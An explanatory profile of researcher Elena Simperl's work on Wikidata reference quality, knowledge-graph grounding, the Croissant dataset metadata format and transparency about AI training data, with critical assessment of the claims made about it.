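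From August 2022 to May 2025, Simperl was deputy head of the Department of Informatics. King's College London announced her appointment as co-director of the institute on 14 May 2025, and she started on 2 June. She shares the post with Sir Bashir Al-Hashimi, the university's senior vice-president for research and special initiatives. They succeeded Carmine Ventre, who had been interim director for two years.

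King's launched the institute in 2022 to connect people working on AI across the university and to give outside partners a single point of contact, according to ELLIS's *Director for King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Chair in Artificial Intelligence*, an advertisement for an earlier director search. By 2025 it had more than 150 affiliated experts, ran an annual public festival, and had trained small British businesses to use AI. In May 2026 King's welcomed 19 "AI+ Fellows", recruited worldwide to work on AI in fields from medicine to music. Simperl said in King's College London's *King's welcomes AI+ Fellows after global search* (2026) that they would help the institute explore how to do science better with AI and what AI means for work.

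The institute held a summit on each of these subjects in 2026. The first, in May, brought over 200 people from government, business, trade unions and research to London to discuss jobs. Simperl joined a discussion with Martha Lane-Fox, who chairs the Mayor of London's taskforce on AI and jobs. In King's College London's *King's welcomes senior UK and global leaders at first AI Summit* (2026), she warned that women make up nearly 60% of workers in the roles most exposed to AI. Exposure usually means that AI could do or change many of a role's tasks, so the figure does not show that women will lose more jobs, but it is a good reason to study whether they will. King's also presented a survey in which seven in ten British people were worried about AI's economic effects. The second summit, in November, covered AI agents in scientific research.

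Simperl also spoke at the institute's April event with Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, on trust and knowledge in the age of generative AI. In February, as an international AI summit began in New Delhi, she set out what she wanted from the year. Keating (2026), in *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*, quotes her as saying it was time to understand whether AI is "genuinely useful for people". To her, this meant testing tools on real tasks, keeping them affordable to run, and using open standards so that tools and data from different providers work together. She is also involved in PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), a £3.5 million project developing ways for regulators and ordinary users without technical training to examine AI systems for harm.

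Outside the university, she is one of ten members of a commission on AI and mental health that the charity Mind launched in July 2026. The others include a psychiatrist, a journalist, a researcher who works from lived experience, and Mind's chief executive, Sarah Hughes. Mind set up the commission after hearing from people whom AI tools had confused, upset or harmed, in some cases by giving them wrong information about serious conditions. Mind's *Mental Health in the Age of AI commission* lists three questions: how AI affects the way people seek help, how to keep them safe when they use it, and what part it plays in unequal access to support. The first call for evidence ran from August to November 2026. The commission has no findings yet, and Mind plans an interim report for January 2027 and final recommendations for July.

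### Wikidata, its people and its bots

Simperl's INSEMTIVES project studied how to persuade people to produce semantic data. It ended in 2012, the year Wikidata started. Wikidata is probably the best example of people producing such data without pay. In *Meet*, an undated King's College London profile, she calls it "a fascinating example of a human-AI system", in which about 25,000 people work alongside hundreds of bots, programs that make edits automatically. Search engines and voice assistants use its data.

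Wikidata stores facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a property and a value. For example, one triple has the painter Diego Velázquez as its subject, "date of birth" as its property and a date as its value. An editor can attach a reference to a triple. In this case the reference is the Spanish Biographical Dictionary, which can also support his date of death.

References matter more on Wikidata than on most databases because it accepts contradictory claims if each has a source. Editors therefore don't have to decide which claim is true, but they do have to judge whether the sources are good. When Simperl and her colleagues began studying the quality of references, Wikidata had automatic checks for inconsistent data but not for references, which were covered only by guidelines that editors enforced unevenly.

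### Are the sources any good?

In *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), Gabriel Amaral, Alessandro Piscopo and colleagues looked for a way to check references on a large scale. Amaral, Simperl and Odinaldo Rodrigues were at King's, Piscopo was at the BBC, and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee was at Southampton. An earlier study by the group had covered only English references with an explicit web address. This one covered six languages and included references that lead to their source indirectly, such as through a catalogue number.

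They took three criteria from Wikidata's own guidelines:

- A relevant reference supports the claim attached to it.
- An authoritative one comes from a source that is unlikely to mislead on purpose.
- An easily accessible one lets a reader find and understand the information with little effort.

The team extracted a random fifth of the items in an April 2020 copy of Wikidata. These items had about 196 million claims, 77% of which had at least one reference. For the quality checks, the team drew 385 references in each of English, Dutch, Swedish, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese, or 2,310 in all.

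Many references lead to a database that returns structured data rather than a web page, so a script first looked up the relevant field and counted the reference as relevant if the field matched the claim. This dealt with roughly 40% of the whole sample, but the share was 71% for English references and only 8% for Dutch ones. Most of the Dutch references led to museums and other heritage institutions whose sites didn't return structured data.

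The rest went to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In one task, workers said whether the page contained the claim, how easy the information was to find and, if they could not find it, why. In the other, they identified the type of author and publisher. The researchers then used a table based on Wikipedia's rules to decide whether that combination counted as authoritative, so the workers did not have to judge authority themselves.

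Workers first had to pass a short test in the language of the sources. The researchers already knew the answers for two of the six references in each batch, so they could spot careless work. Five people judged each reference, and the team used the majority answer, except on ease of use, where it took the median. The workers supplied about 15,300 judgements in total.

In every language, around 90% of the references were relevant, and most were fairly or very easy to use. The English references scored lowest for ease of use, and the English workers agreed with one another least. The subject matter probably explains this more than the language does, since 78% of the English references were about biology and scientific publications, and many opened as raw data that a layperson would struggle to read.

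Amaral and colleagues also judged the sources authoritative overall, but found differences between languages. Wikipedia accounted for 41% of the Japanese references, 33% of the Spanish and 28% of the Portuguese. Wikipedia is a weak source for Wikidata because anyone can edit it and the two projects share many editors. Wikidata had replaced many such references with better ones over the years, but less so in some languages.

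The 90% figure covers only references with working links. Before sampling, the team discarded the 13% of links that had failed, so the figure for all references would be somewhat lower. They also checked each reference against only one of its claims, although a single reference can support many (one astronomical catalogue was attached to more than 1.5 million). The share of Wikidata's claims with good support could therefore be higher or lower than 90%.

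### What machine learning added

The team estimated that Wikidata had over 66 million different references, so paying five people to check each one would be too expensive. Instead, they used the 2,310 checked references to train models that predict whether a reference is relevant, whether it is authoritative, and how easy it is to use.

The models used surface features rather than the content of the sources. These features included the web address, how the editor had recorded the reference, and the kind of claim it supported. The team wanted to know whether they could give an early warning without the need to interpret pages in so many formats. The team tried five types of algorithm, from random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) to neural networks.

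One difficulty was that bad references were scarce. When 90% of the examples are relevant, a model that labels every example "relevant" is right 90% of the time but never identifies an irrelevant one. To compensate, the researchers generated artificial examples of the rarer class to train the models.

They concluded that such models can reliably assist people who check references, and that giving the models the text of the sources might eventually make the process fully automatic. "Assist" seems the right word, because a model of this kind can learn that references to a certain website are often poor, but it can't detect that a normally excellent source gives a different date of birth from the one it is cited for. Its best use is probably to choose which references a person should check first.

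### Text for missing Wikipedia articles

Wikidata can also help where Wikipedia has no article. It identifies each item by a number and attaches names to that number in different languages. Velázquez is Q297 in every language, so facts that an editor entered in Spanish are also available to readers whose language has no Wikipedia article on him, though they still lack the prose an article would provide.

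Simperl worked on this with Kaffee and Pavlos Vougiouklis. The idea is to train a neural network to turn a set of triples into readable text. King's College London's *Professor of Computer Science Elena Simperl named in top 100* (2020) describes tools that do this in several languages to help subjects and languages that have few editors. The same year, Vougiouklis, Simperl and two others published *Point at the Triple*, about summarising triples as text. Kaffee, Vougiouklis and Simperl's *Using natural language generation to bootstrap missing Wikipedia articles* followed online in 2021, taking what its subtitle calls "a human-centric perspective". "Bootstrap" here means that the generated text is a start for an article that people still have to write.

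Language models can now write fluent text about almost anything in many languages, so producing the prose is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2020, but a small Wikipedia community may not be able to check it. "Most Wikipedias in the world don't have enough contributors," Simperl told King's College London. She is now leading a four-year project on how generative AI can support Wikipedia's language communities without compromising the reliability of their content or their cultural autonomy.

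The project covers creating and curating datasets, finding ways for communities to help audit the AI systems, and keeping people involved when they differ in how well they understand AI and how much they trust it. She also wants the communities to be able to contribute to shared collections of AI data in languages that lack them.

The Wikipedias that would gain most from generated articles have the fewest people to catch mistakes in them. If these articles become training data, the next generation of models could repeat the mistakes, and a language with little other text online may not have much to correct them. This is a reason to start with the communities, as the project does, rather than with the number of articles a model could produce.

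### Does curated knowledge stop AI from making things up?

A language model produces answers from patterns in the text it learned from, and it can produce a false answer, known as a hallucination, as fluently as a true one. A knowledge graph stores the fact itself, often with its source. Connecting the two is a form of what Simperl calls grounding. She says hallucinations "start to disappear" when a system has background knowledge that people have curated. She adds that looking up a trusted fact is orders of magnitude cheaper than predicting it each time, and that grounding helps most where there is little data to learn from.

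This is plausible for simple facts. If asked when Velázquez was born, a grounded system would find his Wikidata entry (Q297) and retrieve the date and its reference, so the model would only have to write the sentence. The reader could then check the source. But she gives no figures for how much this reduces errors, and each step can go wrong.

The fact has to be in the graph first. Wikidata is very uneven, and in the 2020 copy more than a third of the web addresses its editors gave directly as references led to a single biology site. A fact that is there may still be wrong. Nearly a quarter of the claims had no reference, though some, such as the sun being a star, hardly need one. About one in ten of the references checked in the 2021 study did not support their claims. Where Wikidata keeps two contradictory claims, any system that uses them has to choose one or tell the user about both.

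The system can also retrieve facts about the wrong Velázquez, or retrieve the right fact that the model then fails to use or garbles. Better curation would do little to prevent either error. Many requests to a chatbot, such as explaining an argument or giving advice, also need more than facts that a graph could store.

The argument about cost also needs qualifying. A lookup costs little once somebody has curated the data, but Simperl said in King's College London's *Reimagining trust in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) that gathering the right knowledge "can be expensive and hard to scale". On Wikidata, volunteers do much of that work unpaid. In the same piece, she warned that AI systems trained on data that reflect existing inequalities can reproduce them. Curated data can have the same problem, because volunteers choose what to write about.

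"Start to disappear" is too strong as a general claim about hallucinations. It is more plausible that grounding would prevent many factual errors, and make the rest easier to trace, when a good knowledge graph covers the question and the system retrieves the right entry. That would still be valuable, particularly for search engines, which answer many questions about people, businesses and events.

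### The Munich fellowship and three European projects

Simperl's work on trustworthy knowledge graphs has taken her back to the Technical University of Munich, where she earned her first degree. She holds a Hans Fischer Senior Fellowship at its Institute for Advanced Study, which Siemens supports, and her King's College London profile still lists it. She is working with the university and Siemens to study how to ensure that knowledge bases follow responsible research practices and comply with regulation. This is harder now that people and algorithms build them together, because a mistake may come from either. She has also recorded a podcast series with Sonja Zillner for Siemens and the university's Institute for LifeLong Learning.

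She applied her interest in participation to other subjects in three European projects. TUM lists the dates of each project and her funding, which is presumably her university's share.

- ACTION (2019–2022, €700,000) was an accelerator for citizen science, research in which members of the public take part. It supported groups that were fighting different forms of pollution.
- IMPETUS (2022–2026, €800,000) supports a network of 125 participatory science initiatives that use technologies such as AI against climate change.
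- MediaFutures (2020–2023, €300,000) brought artists and entrepreneurs together to work on online misinformation and polarisation. Simperl was its scientific and technical director.

### Honours, offices and rankings

The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest international society for computer scientists, named Simperl a Distinguished Member for 2024 for her contributions to knowledge engineering, knowledge graphs and the semantic web. She was one of 56 people in that year's class, which the association announced in February 2025. She is also a fellow of the British Computer Society and of the Royal Society of Arts.

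Her main role in a learned society is president of the Semantic Web Science Association, which oversees the field's leading international conference. She held the post in November 2026, according to her King's profile, and had probably done so for about three years, since her TUM biography, which seems to date from 2023, already lists her as president.

University biographies also mention her rankings on AMiner, an academic search system that has mined data from research publications since 2006. In April 2020, King's reported that AMiner had included her among the most influential scholars in knowledge engineering of the past decade, and in "Women in AI 2000", its list of the most influential women in AI. King's doesn't explain how the rankings are calculated, but since AMiner uses publication data, they presumably depend mostly on how often other researchers cite a scholar's papers.

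If so, it measures attention from other academics. That is relevant to her work on ontologies and datasets, but would miss most of what she did for the start-ups in ODINE and Data Pitch. The ranking is also getting old. Her King's profile still places her in the top 100 "of the last decade", but the ranking is from 2020, so that decade is roughly the 2010s. The ODI describes her as one of AMiner's 2,000 most influential scholars in AI, but doesn't mention that the list King's had reported was one of women. It adds that she is on Stanford University's list of the world's top 2% of scientists, another ranking based on citations. Most recently, in September 2026, she was named in the Foundever AI 100 UK, a list of 100 leaders in AI.

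## What does she do and argue at the Open Data Institute?

Most of Simperl's work at the ODI concerns how to describe the data behind AI systems so that other people can use it, and how much of that data companies should disclose.

Nigel Shadbolt and Tim Berners-Lee founded the institute in 2012. It lists Shadbolt as executive chair and Louise Burke as chief executive. Both founders still hold voting rights, as does Burke, according to Companies House's *Open Data Institute persons with significant control*. The institute no longer works only on open data. Its stated purpose, in its *Sir Nigel Shadbolt in conversation* (2026), is to promote trust in all kinds of data, including data that owners keep private.

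The Org dates Simperl's appointment as the ODI's director of research to March 2023. She had already known the institute for years as a partner in ODINE and Data Pitch. Gefion Thuermer, the head of research, helps her manage the team and is responsible for "scoping, selling and delivering" its research, according to the Open Data Institute's *Gefion Thuermer*. Outside organisations pay for at least some of this research. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, for example, has funded work in the Data-Centric AI programme, which starts from the idea that better data may improve an AI system more than a better model would.

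The Open Data Institute is also working with Britain's Department for Culture, Media and Sport on shared data about volunteering. One aim is for AI agents to find suitable opportunities for people, and the team has an ontology of volunteering and social action for this purpose. Ontologies were also the subject of Simperl's doctorate. The team has also written a framework to help organisations make their data "AI-ready", with criteria for the dataset, its metadata, its governance and the infrastructure around it.

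### What Croissant is for

Someone who downloads an unfamiliar dataset may find a folder of photographs, a spreadsheet with cryptic column names, and a web page that explains in prose how the two fit together. Each person who wants to use the data has to read the page and write a program to load it.

Croissant is a metadata format meant to save them the trouble. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released it in March 2024. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Croissant* that earlier formats each did part of the job. "Datasheets" and "data cards" give people useful background, but in ordinary prose that is hard for software to process. Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their content for search engines, covers a dataset's title and licence but not how its files fit together. Croissant extends schema.org with the missing parts. The description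 is a separate text file, so the publisher doesn't have to change the data.

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) includes an example, a four-layer description of PASS, which is a large collection of photographs with no people in them.

| Layer | What it records | In the PASS example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset metadata | Name, description, licence, creator and so on | A licence that lets anyone reuse the collection if they credit it |
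| Resources | The files and where to download them | An archive of photographs and a table of details about them |
| Structure | How the contents of the files combine into records | One record per photograph |
| Semantics | What kind of thing each value is | An image, a piece of text, a date |

Suppose the archive contains a photograph named 4f2a.jpg (an invented name, shorter than the real ones). A program that reads the description can do the following unaided.

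1. It downloads the archive and the table from the addresses given. It checks each file against a checksum, a code calculated from the file's contents, to make sure that nobody has changed it.
2. It opens the archive and picks out the files whose names end in ".jpg".
3. It removes the ending from each name, which leaves the identifier 4f2a.
4. It looks up 4f2a in the table and finds the date of the photograph.
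5. It passes on a record that contains the image, the identifier and the date.

The user needs only a few lines of code, and the same description works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the main machine learning frameworks. The description also makes the dataset easier to find, because search engines can read it if the publisher embeds it in the dataset's web page. Google Dataset Search can filter for datasets with Croissant descriptions.

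Version 1.1, released in January 2026, can record where data came from and what people have done to it since. It can also state conditions of use, such as "non-commercial only", in a form that software can process. MLCommons (2026) says this allows "automated enforcement of consent and licensing". That is a bit optimistic, because a program will reject data with the wrong licence only if its developer wants it to, and someone who copied photographs without permission can still attach a permissive licence to them.

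### Who made it, and who uses it?

King's College London wrote in 2024 that Simperl had "led on the development" of vocabularies for describing datasets with MLCommons, which could suggest a larger role in Croissant than she had. She co-chairs the working group with Omar Benjelloun of Google. The *Croissant* paper lists its 31 authors alphabetically and includes her among 18 "core contributors". The original specification lists her second of 12, after Benjelloun.

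Her role is perhaps clearest in the extension for responsible AI, which adds fields for details such as who labelled the data and whether it contains personal information. She is the last author of *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), a position that often goes to the senior researcher. The first two authors were also at King's.

Croissant has spread quickly. In 2024 three repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML) described over 400,000 datasets in the format, and by the release of version 1.1 the Open Data Institute counted over 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. These totals don't show how many publishers chose Croissant. Repositories can generate the descriptions from information they already hold, so one platform's decision can add hundreds of thousands at once. When Akhtar and colleagues ran an automatic check of early Croissant files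 on Hugging Face, 25% were invalid.

They also tested whether people could write good descriptions by hand. Nine volunteers filled in 16 fields for ten well-known datasets, with three people working on each dataset. They judged the results on five criteria that followed a 2006 paper on ontology metadata, which Simperl co-wrote under her earlier name. In 25 of the 30 cases, the volunteer thought Croissant captured the important information about the dataset, and most descriptions took between 15 and 30 minutes. The volunteers all came from the group developing Croissant, so people new to the format might take longer and like it less.

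The more worrying result is that three people often described the same dataset differently. Their agreement, scored from 0 to 1 based on overlapping phrases, averaged 0.55 for the general fields and 0.41 for those on responsible AI. Part of the gap is wording, since many of the responsible AI fields ask for free text. But some of the information, particularly about the people who had labelled the data, was missing from the datasets' documentation or hard to extract, and no format can fix that.

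When Croissant first came out, the Open Data Institute said it promised to be "a game changer in AI safety and ethics". The evidence so far mainly shows that it makes data easier to find and load. Simperl was more careful in an interview with MLCommons, where she said that solving problems with Croissant "assumes that the metadata is going to be of good quality", and that good metadata would almost certainly take manual work. She suggested a campaign in which users of the 100 most popular machine learning datasets work together to write excellent descriptions of them. She had worked on the same problem at Innsbruck, where she studied how to get people to do useful but tedious work on data.

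In the same interview, she said she had "mixed feelings" about calling Croissant a standard. A standard that enough people use would let a start-up's tool work with data from other people's tools. But standards committees can take a long time and produce hundreds of pages, and a small laboratory or start-up may not have the resources to take part. The working group tried to get around these problems by developing the format with the repositories and tool-makers that would use it.

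### How much do AI developers disclose?

Croissant is for people who want to describe their data, and many AI companies don't want to, or at least not in public. In 2024 five researchers from the ODI and King's, with Sophia Worth as first author and Simperl as last, investigated how much the public can learn about the data behind AI systems that have caused concern.

For *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) started with the AI Incidents Database, a public collection of cases in which AI reportedly caused harm or nearly did. They took the 135 incidents from January 2022 to March 2024 whose reports mentioned data. After removing duplicates, unnamed systems and a few other cases, they were left with 54 systems.

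For 29 of the 54 systems, they couldn't identify the underlying model, so they couldn't look up its data. These included all seven self-driving systems and all five facial recognition systems in the sample. The 25 models they could identify were mostly chatbots and image generators, whose names tend to appear in the press.

They then scored these 25 models on ten indicators from Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment of what AI companies disclose. A model got a point for each indicator if its developer had published some significant information about it, even if incomplete. The average score was two out of ten, and nine models scored zero.

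| Information about the data | Share of the 25 models |
|---|---|
| How the developer curated it | 40% |
| How the developer filtered out harmful material | 40% |
| How much there was | 36% |
| Where it came from | 24% |
| Whether it included personal information | 12% |
| Who created it | 8% |
| How the developer chose the sources | 8% |
| Whether it included copyrighted material | 4% |
| Its licences | 0% |

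The 4% is one model, Adobe's Firefly. So the questions that have led to the most lawsuits were among those developers answered least.

One researcher did all the sampling and scoring, and unlike Stanford's researchers, the team didn't ask the companies whether it had missed anything, so some scores may be too low. The sample is also a poor guide to AI in general, because it included only systems that had caused trouble, and the database leans towards large companies and English-language news. Still, the result is close to what Stanford found for ten leading models in 2023. The 29 systems that never got a score may be the more important finding, because someone harmed by a facial recognition system can hardly ask about its training data without knowing which model it uses.

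The situation since then doesn't look much better. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), eight companies scored zero on all five indicators for training data, such as its size and languages. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which let anyone download their models, disclosed the size of their data but almost nothing about what happens to the models after release.

### Should openness include the data?

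In a 2023 article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Simperl, Jack Hardinges and Shadbolt called for developers to be more open about the data behind foundation models. (A foundation model is a large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that developers can adapt to many uses.) Simperl doesn't think an open model is enough, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are good examples of why. People can download and run their models, yet have little idea what data the models learned from.

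Worth and colleagues give a case where this mattered. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used in training the image generator Stable Diffusion. They could examine LAION-5B because it was openly available, but they couldn't easily establish which other models had used it, since developers often don't disclose their training data.

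*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that developers who withheld information cited legal exposure for data and trade secrets for details about their models. The legal worry is real, because a company that lists the copyrighted books it trained on gives claimants evidence to use against it. But authors want the list for the same reason, and it is hard to see why the public should accept a company's fear of losing in court as a reason for secrecy. Trade secrets seem a better reason, at least for the exact mixture of data, which may have cost a lot to work out.

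Privacy is a stronger objection. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) warns that developers who disclose private training data could face serious legal and ethical risks, and that anonymised or synthetic data carries risks of its own. These are reasons not to publish the data, but much weaker reasons not to describe it. A hospital can state how many scans it used, from which years and with what consent, without releasing any of them, and a Croissant file doesn't normally contain the data it describes. Worth, Simperl and their co-authors accept that privacy, security and cost need more study, but they object to "vague and high-level counter-arguments" that block disclosure even where the developer could deal with the problem.

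People who want more openness raise a different objection. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such rules won't make companies accountable while the practices and reasons behind a dataset remain hidden. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) gives examples from the two laws, and from EU privacy law, of duties to disclose how developers collected or processed data, but no examples of duties to disclose developers' contracts with data suppliers, who labelled the data, or what the labellers earned.

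Simperl would probably agree with much of this. The indicators in the 2024 study include how a developer chose and curated its sources, and Croissant's responsible AI fields cover some of the labelling work. But Orr's point applies to Croissant too. A provenance record can show that a company threw away half of its web pages, but a reader will learn why only if someone wrote the reason down. Worth and colleagues call transparency a prerequisite for regulation and informed decisions, which seems about right. They don't claim that it solves the ethical problems of AI.

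### Public data and public participation

Governments hold much data that AI developers could use, and Simperl began advising on how to publish it before she joined the ODI. In April 2021 she became chief scientific adviser to a six-year EU project to create data.europa.eu, a portal that replaced two earlier ones, according to King's College London's *King's Professor appointed chief scientific adviser* (2021). The ODI has since helped add Croissant to CKAN, open-source software for running data portals. Public bodies that use CKAN can now generate Croissant descriptions automatically, including the names and types of a table's columns.

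The British government plans a National Data Library to make public-sector data easier to use. The ODI has built a working prototype, NDL-Lite, and Simperl has written about it for the technology site The Stack, which presented the prototype as showing the way forward. The prototype is useful because officials can try it instead of arguing about what such a library might be. But it can't settle the harder question of who should have access to sensitive data, such as health or tax records, and on what terms.

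Simperl also wants the public to have a bigger part in AI. In May 2024 she joined the AI advisory board of OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology. She told King's College London that the web had brought huge benefits in its "original, open, participatory form", as opposed to today's "siloed corporate platforms", and added, "It's time to do the same for AI." The comparison is less reassuring than she may have intended, because the open web turned into those platforms. AI companies later trained their models on much of what people had freely published there, and openness alone didn't give those people a say.

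The most detailed documentation of datasets is written mainly for developers, so the 2024 study recommends finding out what other people need to know, including those affected by an AI system. A job applicant rejected by an automated interview, for instance, has little use for a list of file formats but might want to know whether the training data included anyone like them.
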